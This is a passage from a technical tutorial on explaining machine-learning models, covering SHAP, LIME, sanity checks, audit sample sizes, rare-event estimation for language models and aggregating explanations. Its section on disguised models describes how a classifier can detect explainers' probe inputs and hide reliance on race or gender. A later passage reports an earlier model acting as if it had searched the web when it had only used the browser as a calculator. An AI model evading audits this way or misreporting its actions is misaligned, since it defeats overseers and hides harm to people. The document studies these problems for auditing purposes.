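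Two methods can disagree and both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the methods people compare calculate different quantities, so they need not agree. In the loan example, the repayment record has a SHAP value of 1/8 even though changing the record has no effect, and both results are correct. The paper advises checking first that the methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then that they treat missing features the same way.

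Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that their explanations are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement an adjustable goal of training, so a developer can increase it on purpose. Methods that share a flaw can also agree on a wrong explanation.

Even a sound explanation applies only to the model it came from. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used one method, SHAP, and found that models of different types can make the same predictions but receive different explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the lender retrains its model, the reviewer cannot carry over the old explanations, even if the decisions look the same.

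### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model learned should change if the learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction, in two ways. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The other trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise.

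Plain gradients passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After much of the network had become random, its signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible in its maps, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken them for real explanations.

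Later work showed that the test's results are less conclusive than they had seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. Passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way, so an explanation can pass and still be unfaithful to how the model made its decision.

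The same check has exposed a problem in research on language models. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Researchers often judge them by whether another language model can describe each feature well enough to predict where it is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models scored similarly, especially the larger ones. But features from the random models tended to respond to single words or word fragments, while those from the later layers of trained models were less word-specific. A feature with a clear, well-tested label may therefore reflect only the input text, rather than anything the model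 learned.

### Models built to receive harmless explanations

The checks so far are meant to find honest mistakes, but a lender might want to hide how its model makes decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that this is possible. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike any real case. A model that can detect these inputs can give unbiased outputs for them while still discriminating against real people.

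The researchers began with a model that classified defendants in Florida as high or low risk purely by race, and then disguised it. On cases held out for testing, LIME always ranked an irrelevant feature first. SHAP ranked something other than race first in 84% of cases, or 67% when the disguise used two irrelevant features. The version designed to fool LIME still made the same decision as the original model for every defendant in the test, and the version designed to fool SHAP did so for 91%. A similar disguise hid a loan model's reliance on gender from LIME in 91% of cases and from SHAP in 85%.

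Rerunning LIME with different neighbourhood sizes did not expose the disguise, so stable explanations are not necessarily accurate. Comparing methods worked better, because SHAP still exposed a model disguised against LIME. The simplest check is to count the real decisions by group. These models based their decisions on race or gender alone, so the count would have revealed the pattern without any explanation.

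*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. But in a 2026 review, Günther and colleagues cite other ways to manipulate explanations, including developing a model so that its explanations always look harmless.

### How many decisions an outside auditor needs

Applicants usually cannot run a lender's model, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they received and check them against one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data this would take.

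Here, an explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around the applicant. Its local error is the share of people in that region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor picks a threshold γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local error is at least that high. The most important quantity is λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. For anchors, λ is the lowest coverage of any rule.

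Let ε be the tolerance the auditor allows in the estimate, and c₀ and c₁ fixed constants. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations on which it fails with a probability of at least 1/3 if the number of decisions is no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

On the other hand, a simple procedure succeeds with a number of decisions that, leaving out constants and logarithms, is about

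1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²)

For small ε, both grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The auditor can test a rule only against other people who fall in its region, and seeing k of them takes k/λ decisions on average. The anchor "new customer with a high income" covers a quarter of applicants, so the auditor needs about 40 decisions to see ten relevant ones. If a rule covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about ten million decisions.

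Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the correct class alternates from one sphere to the next. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one in a billion, so collecting ten decisions from such a region would take more than 11 billion applicants on average.

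This was a constructed example, and the researchers think that auditing anchors is feasible on data with few features. The audit is difficult because the auditor has to wait for applicants who fall inside the region. An auditor with permission to run the model could create ten realistic applicants inside the region, however small it is, and test the rule on them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that outside auditors need more access to the model. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values don't come with a region. Passing the audit would show that the explanations fit the decisions, but it would not prove that they are honest.

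### How errors add up across many explanations

Suppose the reviewer checks 100 explanations, and each then has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To be 95% sure that all 100 are right, the reviewer would need each one to have about a 99.95% chance of being right.

The reviewer can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of explanations. If all 59 explanations in a sample pass a reliable check, an error rate of 5% or more is hard to believe, because it would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

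The assumption that explanations err independently is often the weaker one. Explanations from the same method share its flaws, and with a disguised model, nearly all of them can be wrong in the same direction. Collecting more of them then makes a false conclusion look better supported.

If the errors are independent, their effect depends on the claim. The claim that income is the main reason more often than repayment record is fairly robust when the lead is large. If income comes first in 80 of 100 explanations and repayment record in the other 20, ten errors cannot reverse the order, and more than ten would occur only about 1% of the time. If the split is 52 to 48, two errors could erase the lead.

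If the explanation method has a 5% error rate, 100 explanations cannot establish that the model uses a feature in under 1% of decisions. The feature could be missing from all 100 because the method overlooked it, or appear in three of them by mistake.

One correct explanation is enough to show that the model sometimes uses ethnicity, so errors in the others do no harm. But if only three explanations out of 100 mention ethnicity, they may all be among the five or so that are wrong. The reviewer should change the applicant's ethnicity in those three cases and run the model again to see whether its decision changes. The same test keeps a wrong explanation from seeming to disprove the opposite claim, that the model never uses ethnicity.

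A claim that the model always follows one procedure is more vulnerable to errors. A single wrong account of the internal steps can seem to refute it, and rerunning the model on changed inputs may not show which account is right. A rule that the reviewer builds from all 100 explanations is also vulnerable if every part has to be correct, because it then has a 0.6% chance of being right, the same as the chance that all 100 explanations are correct.

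## Choosing which decisions to explain

An explanation can pass every check and still mislead if it comes from an unusual case. In the loan example, the reviewer drew a false conclusion from four faithful explanations because all four files belonged to new customers. How a reviewer picks decisions therefore affects which claims about the whole model the explanations can support.

| How the reviewer picks decisions | What the explanations can support | What they leave open |
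|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | How often the model uses X, within a margin of error | Most rare behaviour |
| At random within each group | How often the model uses X in each group, and overall after weighting | Differences between groups the reviewer didn't think of |
| For variety | Which features matter somewhere in the pool | How often they matter |
| Because something looks wrong | That the model sometimes does X | How often it does X, and faults that look normal |

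With all four methods, one correct explanation still proves that the model sometimes uses X, and no sample proves that it never does.

### Random samples and rare rules

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so shares in the sample estimate shares in the population. That suits claims about frequency, but a random sample can easily miss rare behaviour. Imagine that a stray rule affects one of the model's decisions in 500. Each random draw misses it with a probability of 499/500, so the chance that 300 explanations all miss it is

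(499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The reviewer would need about 1,500 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing the rule even once.

Finding no fault in a random sample of explanations puts an upper limit on a fault's frequency, just as it did for the error rate of the explanations. A reviewer who finds no fault in 300 random explanations can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 1%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of explanations reviewed. For a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 faulty decisions.

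The limit also depends on three assumptions. The draws have to be random, so a folder of files that a manager put together doesn't qualify. The reviewer has to recognise the fault on sight. If they notice it only half the time, the limit doubles to 2%, and they need about 3,000 explanations for a 95% chance of spotting the one-in-500 rule. Finally, the conditions of use have to stay the same.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calculated such a limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They audited about 700,000 sampled exchanges for kinds of misbehaviour not already on their list, and found none. Their limit was 0.003%, about seven times the 0.0004% obtained by dividing three by 700,000, because they assumed that the audit would catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to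 ten new kinds at once. The evidence that the audit is this sensitive comes from a single case, in which running it on simulated conversations would have caught an earlier model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

### Sampling within groups

If only one loan applicant in 200 is an existing customer, a random sample of 300 applicants will include one or two existing customers on average, and has a 22% chance of including none. The reviewer could instead draw 150 new and 150 existing customers at random. The explanations would then show plainly that repayment records matter for every existing customer.

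Repayment records would matter in half of this sample, but they matter in only 0.5% of all decisions. To estimate the overall share, the reviewer must weight each group by its real size: 0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. Sampling this way also gives a looser upper limit for new customers' decisions, because 150 clean explanations put the limit at 2%, while nearly 300 would have put it at 1%.

The method works only if the reviewer picks a useful division. Splitting the sample by region would not help if existing customers were equally scarce in every region.

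### Behaviour too rare for ordinary samples

Language models may answer millions of people, so developers care about failures far rarer than one in 500. An event with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary samples (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026), and a reliable estimate takes several occurrences. Estimating a probability of about one in 100,000 may take around a million samples (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026).

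Chance also affects each answer, so a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An explanation of one answer may therefore reveal little about the other answers the same prompt could produce.

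Their remedy extends the idea of weighting groups. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample k answers from the altered version, and correct for the change:

estimate = (1/k) Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] × h(xᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and the altered model, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

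Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it at intervals, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drop some of the others, and reweight those that remain so that the total probability stays the same. Misjudging which partial answers are promising makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a series of thresholds that get closer to the event, and about a tenth of the remaining samples pass each one. Five thresholds reach a probability of one in 100,000. The estimates apply to a stated distribution of prompts.

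An estimate of zero from these methods may be wrong. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and so returned exactly zero, although the true probability was positive.

Researchers can also extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution.

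All of these techniques need an automatic test for the behaviour in question. They can measure a fault that someone already suspects, but a reviewer who reads explanations may also find one that nobody had thought to test for.

### Picking for variety

Random samples often contain many near-identical explanations, which waste a reader's time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed the "submodular pick" along with LIME. It starts with explanations of a pool of decisions and selects a few that together cover as many important features as possible. Clustering similar explanations and reading one from each cluster serves a similar purpose.

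Let W_ij be the size of the weight that feature j has in explanation i. For text, the importance of feature j is

I_j = √( Σᵢ W_ij )

The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

c(V) = Σⱼ 1[ W_ij > 0 for some i in V ] × I_j

The reader sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. Finding the best set of that size is NP-hard, so the algorithm adds one explanation at a time, always the one that raises coverage the most. The result has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

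In a simple version using the loan model, a feature has a weight of 1 in a file if changing it alone would reverse the decision, and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a weight of 1 in four of the eight files, so its importance is √4 = 2. With a budget of two explanations, the algorithm might start with the new customer who has a high income and a bad record. That explanation includes income and customer status, so coverage is 4. Only a file from an existing customer can add the repayment record and raise coverage to 6, so the algorithm picks one next. Explanations of two files picked at random would include all three features only 43% of the time.

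But the algorithm can choose only from the pool it receives. If the pool contains only new customers, none of the explanations will include the repayment record. Coverage also doesn't measure how often a feature matters. After two files, a third would add nothing to coverage, but the reader still wouldn't know whether repayment records decide half of all cases or one in 200.

In experiments, seeing explanations of varied decisions helped people find problems. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between their newsgroup classifier, which relied on message headers, and a version trained on cleaned data. The original was more accurate on the newsgroup test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers saw explanations for six documents. They were much better at identifying the model that would work better on new pages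 when the algorithm had picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random.

The importance score is questionable, however. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that it favours words that occur often, including "the" and "and". When they removed words from documents in order of this score, the model's predictions changed only slightly more than when they removed words at random. They also object that nobody had shown the picked cases to represent the model's general behaviour.

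### Picking failures and successes

Complaints, errors and odd outputs are good places to look for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned that the model might be using snow or the background. Afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the model fell from ten to three.

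Those ten pictures could prove only that the classifier sometimes relies on snow. The evidence for the general claim came from 60 other photos, on which the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Past failures are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a new model's behaviour after release. One used prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past, and the other used a random sample of past conversations, for which the new model wrote the next reply. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for the past failures.

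Sampling conversations at random did not guarantee accurate rates. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and real use.

Picking successes causes the same problem in reverse. Suppose a developer explains 100 decisions, finds five in which the model weighed the evidence as intended, and publishes only those five. The published explanations would look the same whether the model did this in all of the other 95 decisions or in none of them. They show that the model sometimes works as intended, but to know how often, a reader needs to know how many decisions the developer tried to explain and what the unpublished results were. Lindsey and colleagues give such a figure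 for their attribution graphs, which provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Even a consistent pattern across many cases may reflect the dataset rather than the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked for what the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron, a single unit of the network, have in common, which is a common way to work out what the neuron represents.

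On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these datasets would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion about the neuron.

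The researchers then tested whether this was a general problem. They took sentences from four datasets and showed annotators sets of ten, without saying which sets were random and which contained the sentences that activated a neuron most. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random ones, so the patterns were mostly real. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

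Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each dataset covers only a small part of language. BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the top ten sentences often resemble one another for reasons unrelated to what the neuron encodes. People sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The researchers advise testing any interpretation on several datasets. They did find some directions in the model's internal activity that were linked to the same words in all four datasets.

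Researchers now more often study features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether such features also respond to new text that resembles their top examples. Most of the 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable did, but 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated most of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. A feature that seems to stand for "harmful requests" may therefore miss many harmful requests. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. The test also left out 79% of the features sampled from the largest one, many because they were too rare, so it may have missed the hardest cases.

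The size of the sample also matters. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), 15% of the features in a large autoencoder never became active in ten million tokens (words or parts of words) of text, so nobody could learn from that sample what those features respond to. A feature's absence from an autoencoder is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, and in one case the autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

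### When the population changes

The claim that repayment records affect under 1% of decisions holds only while existing customers are rare. If the lender invites them to apply and they become half of all applicants, repayment records will affect half of all decisions. A reviewer who sampled each group separately can update the estimate by changing each group's weight, as long as the mix of people within each group has stayed the same. This isn't possible with a random sample that contained no existing customers.

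A changed population matters more in some cases than in others. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public chats from 2023 and 2024 in place of recent conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so old data from different users still gave a rough guide. But Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19%. A small change in how people phrase their requests could therefore make a rare failure common.

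Past use may also lack certain inputs. If no existing customer had ever applied to the lender, even a sample of a million past decisions would not include one. Williams and colleagues warn that new abilities, such as access to a new tool, may bring failures that old conversations don't trigger. Sampling more of the risky conversations would not reveal those failures. The reviewer can still write an application from an imaginary existing customer, run the model on it and explain the decision. This can show that the model would use the repayment record, but the share of decisions the record would affect depends on how many existing customers apply.

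## Combining feature scores into a summary of the model

A reviewer who has chosen and checked several hundred explanations cannot keep them all in mind, so the next step is to combine them into a summary. Every summary leaves something out. The loan model is small enough that we can see what is lost by calculating every SHAP value for every kind of applicant and comparing each summary with the known rule.

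### SHAP values for every applicant

The model approves the new customer with a high income and a bad repayment record. This applicant's three features can be revealed in six orders. The table shows how far each feature shifts the expected approval rate in each order, starting from the average of 0.5.

| Order | Income | Repayment record | Customer status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, status | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
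| Income, status, record | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Record, income, status | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Record, status, income | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Status, income, record | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Status, record, income | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.375 | −0.125 | +0.25 |

The three SHAP values add up to 0.5. Adding the average output of 0.5 makes 1, which means approval. The same calculation for all eight kinds of applicant gives the following values.

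| Applicant | Decision | Income | Repayment record | Customer status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, high income, good record | Approve | +0.375 | +0.125 | 0 |
| New, high income, bad record | Approve | +0.375 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| New, low income, good record | Decline | −0.375 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| New, low income, bad record | Decline | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Existing, high income, good record | Approve | +0.125 | +0.375 | 0 |
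| Existing, high income, bad record | Decline | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Existing, low income, good record | Approve | −0.125 | +0.375 | +0.25 |
| Existing, low income, bad record | Decline | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

### What averages hide

The signed means are all zero, and the same happens with other models. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moves the expected output up or down from its average, and these movements cancel out over the whole population. A nonzero signed mean mostly shows that the explained cases differ from the population used to compute the average.

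Most people therefore drop the signs and use the mean absolute value. If φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j in explanation i, and there are m explanations, the importance of feature j is

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

This is common in medicine. For example, *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, which concerns children with sepsis, ranks the model's features this way.

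In the loan example, customer status ranks last, although it determines which rule applies. It affects as many decisions as income or repayment record, but only in combination with one of them, and SHAP splits the credit for a combination equally between the features involved. Income and repayment record each get half the credit for their combination with customer status, plus full credit for the effects they have alone.

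Measures that apply the Shapley formula directly to the whole model have the same problem. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes one based on the share of the output's variance that each set of features explains. Its scores add up to 100%, which makes them easier to interpret than averages of SHAP values. The loan model's scores are 37.5% for income, 37.5% for repayment record and 25% for status, so status still ranks last. SAGE, a related measure covered in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, divides up the model's predictive performance instead. It requires the correct answers, such as who repaid their loan, and a feature can score low because the model uses it badly.

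Dropping the signs also removes the direction of an effect. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can have the largest mean absolute SHAP value and still have no overall direction, for instance if very low and very high values both raise the output. The paper proposes fitting a weighted sum of the top features to the model's outputs, then reporting the weights and the quality of the fit alongside the importance scores. On the loan model, with all quantities on a standard scale, the weights are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for repayment record and 0 for status. The sum accounts for only half of the variation in the decisions, and this poor fit is the only sign that the zero for status is misleading.

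Averaging also hides rare, large effects. Suppose a version of the loan model gives scores between 0 and 1, and a fraud flag, which one applicant in 500 has, lowers the score by 0.8. The flagged applicants add only 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 to the flag's mean absolute SHAP value. Everyone else gets a tiny positive value for not having the flag, which brings the total to about 0.0032. A feature that moves every score up or down by 0.01 would rarely change a decision, but it would rank well above the flag.

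According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, users can sort features by their largest absolute value instead of the mean to look for such effects. The flag would then score about 0.8. But this ranking depends on a single case per feature, so one wrong explanation can put a feature at the top. It also helps only if the sample includes a flagged applicant.

### Combining word weights

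With text, a word's importance also depends on how the summary treats the many documents that don't contain it. In 2019, van der Linden and colleagues compared Iⱼ, the importance score from LIME's submodular pick, with two alternatives. Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight of word j in explanation i, and nⱼ the number of explanations in which the word has a weight.

- Average importance: Aⱼ = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / nⱼ
- Homogeneity-weighted importance: (1 − hⱼ) × Iⱼ

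The quantity hⱼ measures how evenly a word's importance spreads over the classes, from 0 for the most concentrated word to 1 for the most evenly spread. The average avoids LIME's bias towards frequent words, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs.

The researchers tested all three scores on two neural networks. One classified sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The researchers removed words from each text in order of combined importance, up to 20 words per sentence and 50 per post, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell.

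Both alternatives did clearly better than LIME's own score, which barely beat random removal overall and did not beat it for the first few words. The average did slightly better on the reviews, and the homogeneity-weighted version did better on the newsgroup posts. Those posts cover 20 topics, and a word that is decisive for one topic can have small weights in posts about the others, which lowers its average. Removing words produces texts unlike those the networks learned from, but random removal does too, so the results still show that the choice of formula matters. The comparison covers only two small networks and one explanation method.

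### When a small average permits dropping a feature

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proves that a model can depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every real case. This can happen because most SHAP programs draw values for the features they have not yet revealed without regard to the ones already revealed, so they run the model on combinations that no real case has. The model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel out its behaviour on real ones.

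The paper's counterexample is a function on ring-shaped data, but a smaller example works the same way. Suppose a model scores applicants by income and savings. Real applicants come in four equally common kinds, each with an average value for exactly one of the two features. Their scores are in bold.

| | Low savings | Average savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | **1/3** | 1 |
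| Average income | **1/2** | 1/2 | **1/2** |
| High income | 0 | **2/3** | 0 |

Among real applicants with average savings, those with a high income score twice as much as those with a low income, so the model uses income. But for an applicant with average savings and a high income, income has a SHAP value of zero. If the program reveals income first, it fills in savings at random. Half the time it picks average savings and the score is 2/3, and half the time it creates an unreal applicant with a score of 0. The expected score therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the program reveals savings first, the high income raises the expected score from 1/2 to 2/3, which cancels out the fall. Income also has a SHAP value of zero for the other three kinds of real applicant.

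The fix is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values and averaging them. Shuffling creates all nine combinations, including high income with high savings, where income has a SHAP value of −1/3. The mean absolute SHAP value for income then rises from 0 to 1/12, which shows that the model uses income.

The researchers prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of feature values that shuffling can produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature across those combinations. They also prove a bound for features whose SHAP values are small on average. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model on shuffled data with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar result holds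 for KernelSHAP, the most popular method of approximating SHAP values.

This guarantee requires very small averages. With 20 features, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value must be at most 0.000025 to ensure a mean squared error below 0.01. The guarantee covers error on shuffled data, but real applicants may be concentrated in combinations that shuffling rarely produces. Even a small average error on real data can hide serious errors for a few people. Ignoring the fraud flag would cause a mean squared error of only about 0.0013, but each flagged applicant's score would be about 0.8 too high.

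### Plotting all the values

A plot can show much of the detail that an average discards. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast way to calculate exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees, which makes it practical to explain every case in a dataset. The paper's summary plot has a row for each feature, with one dot per person in each row. A dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

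The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years, using data on 14,407 people. Several medical tests had low average importance but a very large effect on a few individuals. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk. The researchers interpret this to mean that an abnormal test result can signal an early death in many ways, but an unusually long life in only a few.

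In a summary plot of the loan model, half of the dots for customer status would be at zero, a quarter at −0.25 and a quarter at +0.25, with both new and existing customers at each of the nonzero values. A viewer would see that status sometimes matters and that its effect has no fixed direction, but couldn't tell why, because the plot doesn't show which dots in different rows belong to the same applicant.

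A dependence plot shows one feature at a time, plotting its value against its SHAP value. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts depending on age, so the dots at 180 spread out vertically. In the loan model, a high income has a SHAP value of 0.375 for new customers and 0.125 for existing ones. Colouring the dots by customer status would make that difference obvious, but the viewer has to think of doing this.

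Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP values give each feature one number, which mixes its own effect with its share of any joint effects with other features. Lundberg and colleagues also calculate interaction values, which separate the two. These are the average sizes for the loan model.

| Effect | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|
| Income alone | 0.25 |
| Repayment record alone | 0.25 |
| Customer status alone | 0 |
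| Status combined with income | 0.25 |
| Status combined with repayment record | 0.25 |
| Income combined with repayment record | 0 |

This table shows that status has no effect by itself and works only through the other two features. Such a table gets long with more features, because 20 features form 190 pairs. It would also still mix effects that require three or more features with those of pairs.

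Plotting feature scores over time can reveal when something goes wrong. For a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, Lundberg and colleagues divided the prediction error, rather than the prediction, among the features. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms showed when it began. The same kind of plot also revealed a real, temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

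### Averaging within groups

Cohort explanations summarise a model's behaviour for one group at a time, such as new or existing customers in the loan example. Among new customers, only income affects the decision, yet the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.375 for income, 0.125 for repayment record and 0.125 for status. Repayment record and status get credit because the calculation compares new customers with all applicants, including existing ones. *VARSHAP* (2025) criticises SHAP for this dependence on the model's behaviour far from the case being explained.

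In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recalculate the explanations using only data from each group. New customers have average values of 0.5 for income and 0 for the other two features, while existing customers have 0.5 for repayment record and 0 for the other two. Both summaries are right, but status gets zero in each because it doesn't vary within a group, so the reader also needs to know what defines the groups.

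If the groups aren't known in advance, CohEx searches for them. It begins with random groups of similar cases, explains each case using only its own group, and regroups the cases so that those in a group have similar explanations. It repeats this until the groups stop improving, then starts again from other random groups and keeps the best result.

To test whether a group's explanation depended on the model's behaviour outside the group, the researchers replaced some of the model's outputs there with random ones. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, CohEx's explanations changed by 0.5 on their measure, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 for three other methods. But CohEx's groups varied between runs. They scored 44% on a scale where 100% means identical groups, while a method that divides the data with a decision tree scored 100%. A reviewer who relies on groups found by CohEx should therefore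 check whether they reappear in another run.

### Clustering explanations

Another approach is to cluster the explanations, but the result depends on what counts as similar. Sorting the loan model's eight sets of SHAP values into the two tightest clusters separates approved applicants from declined ones, which the decisions already show. Clustering the same values without their signs reveals the division that matters, between new and existing customers.

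For images, a heatmap marks the pixels that counted towards a prediction. Grouping similar heatmaps into clusters can be far more informative than averaging them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, note that a network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow or wheelhouse. The average heatmap highlights only the centre of the image.

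Their method shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters them and shows the clusters to a person. They used it on a classifier that was good at recognising horses in a standard set of 9,963 photos. About a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag, a line of text naming where the photo came from. Clustering revealed four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one in upright photos and the other in wide photos. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

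Individual heatmaps had already pointed to the tag, so clustering mainly showed how it fitted in with the classifier's other strategies. In a second model, a neural network trained on the same photos, clustering helped the researchers find something new. They had looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes. The clusters showed that the network identified some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image. This padding, added to make every photo square, was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Activity at the border could look like noise in one heatmap, but it was hard to dismiss in a whole cluster of them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

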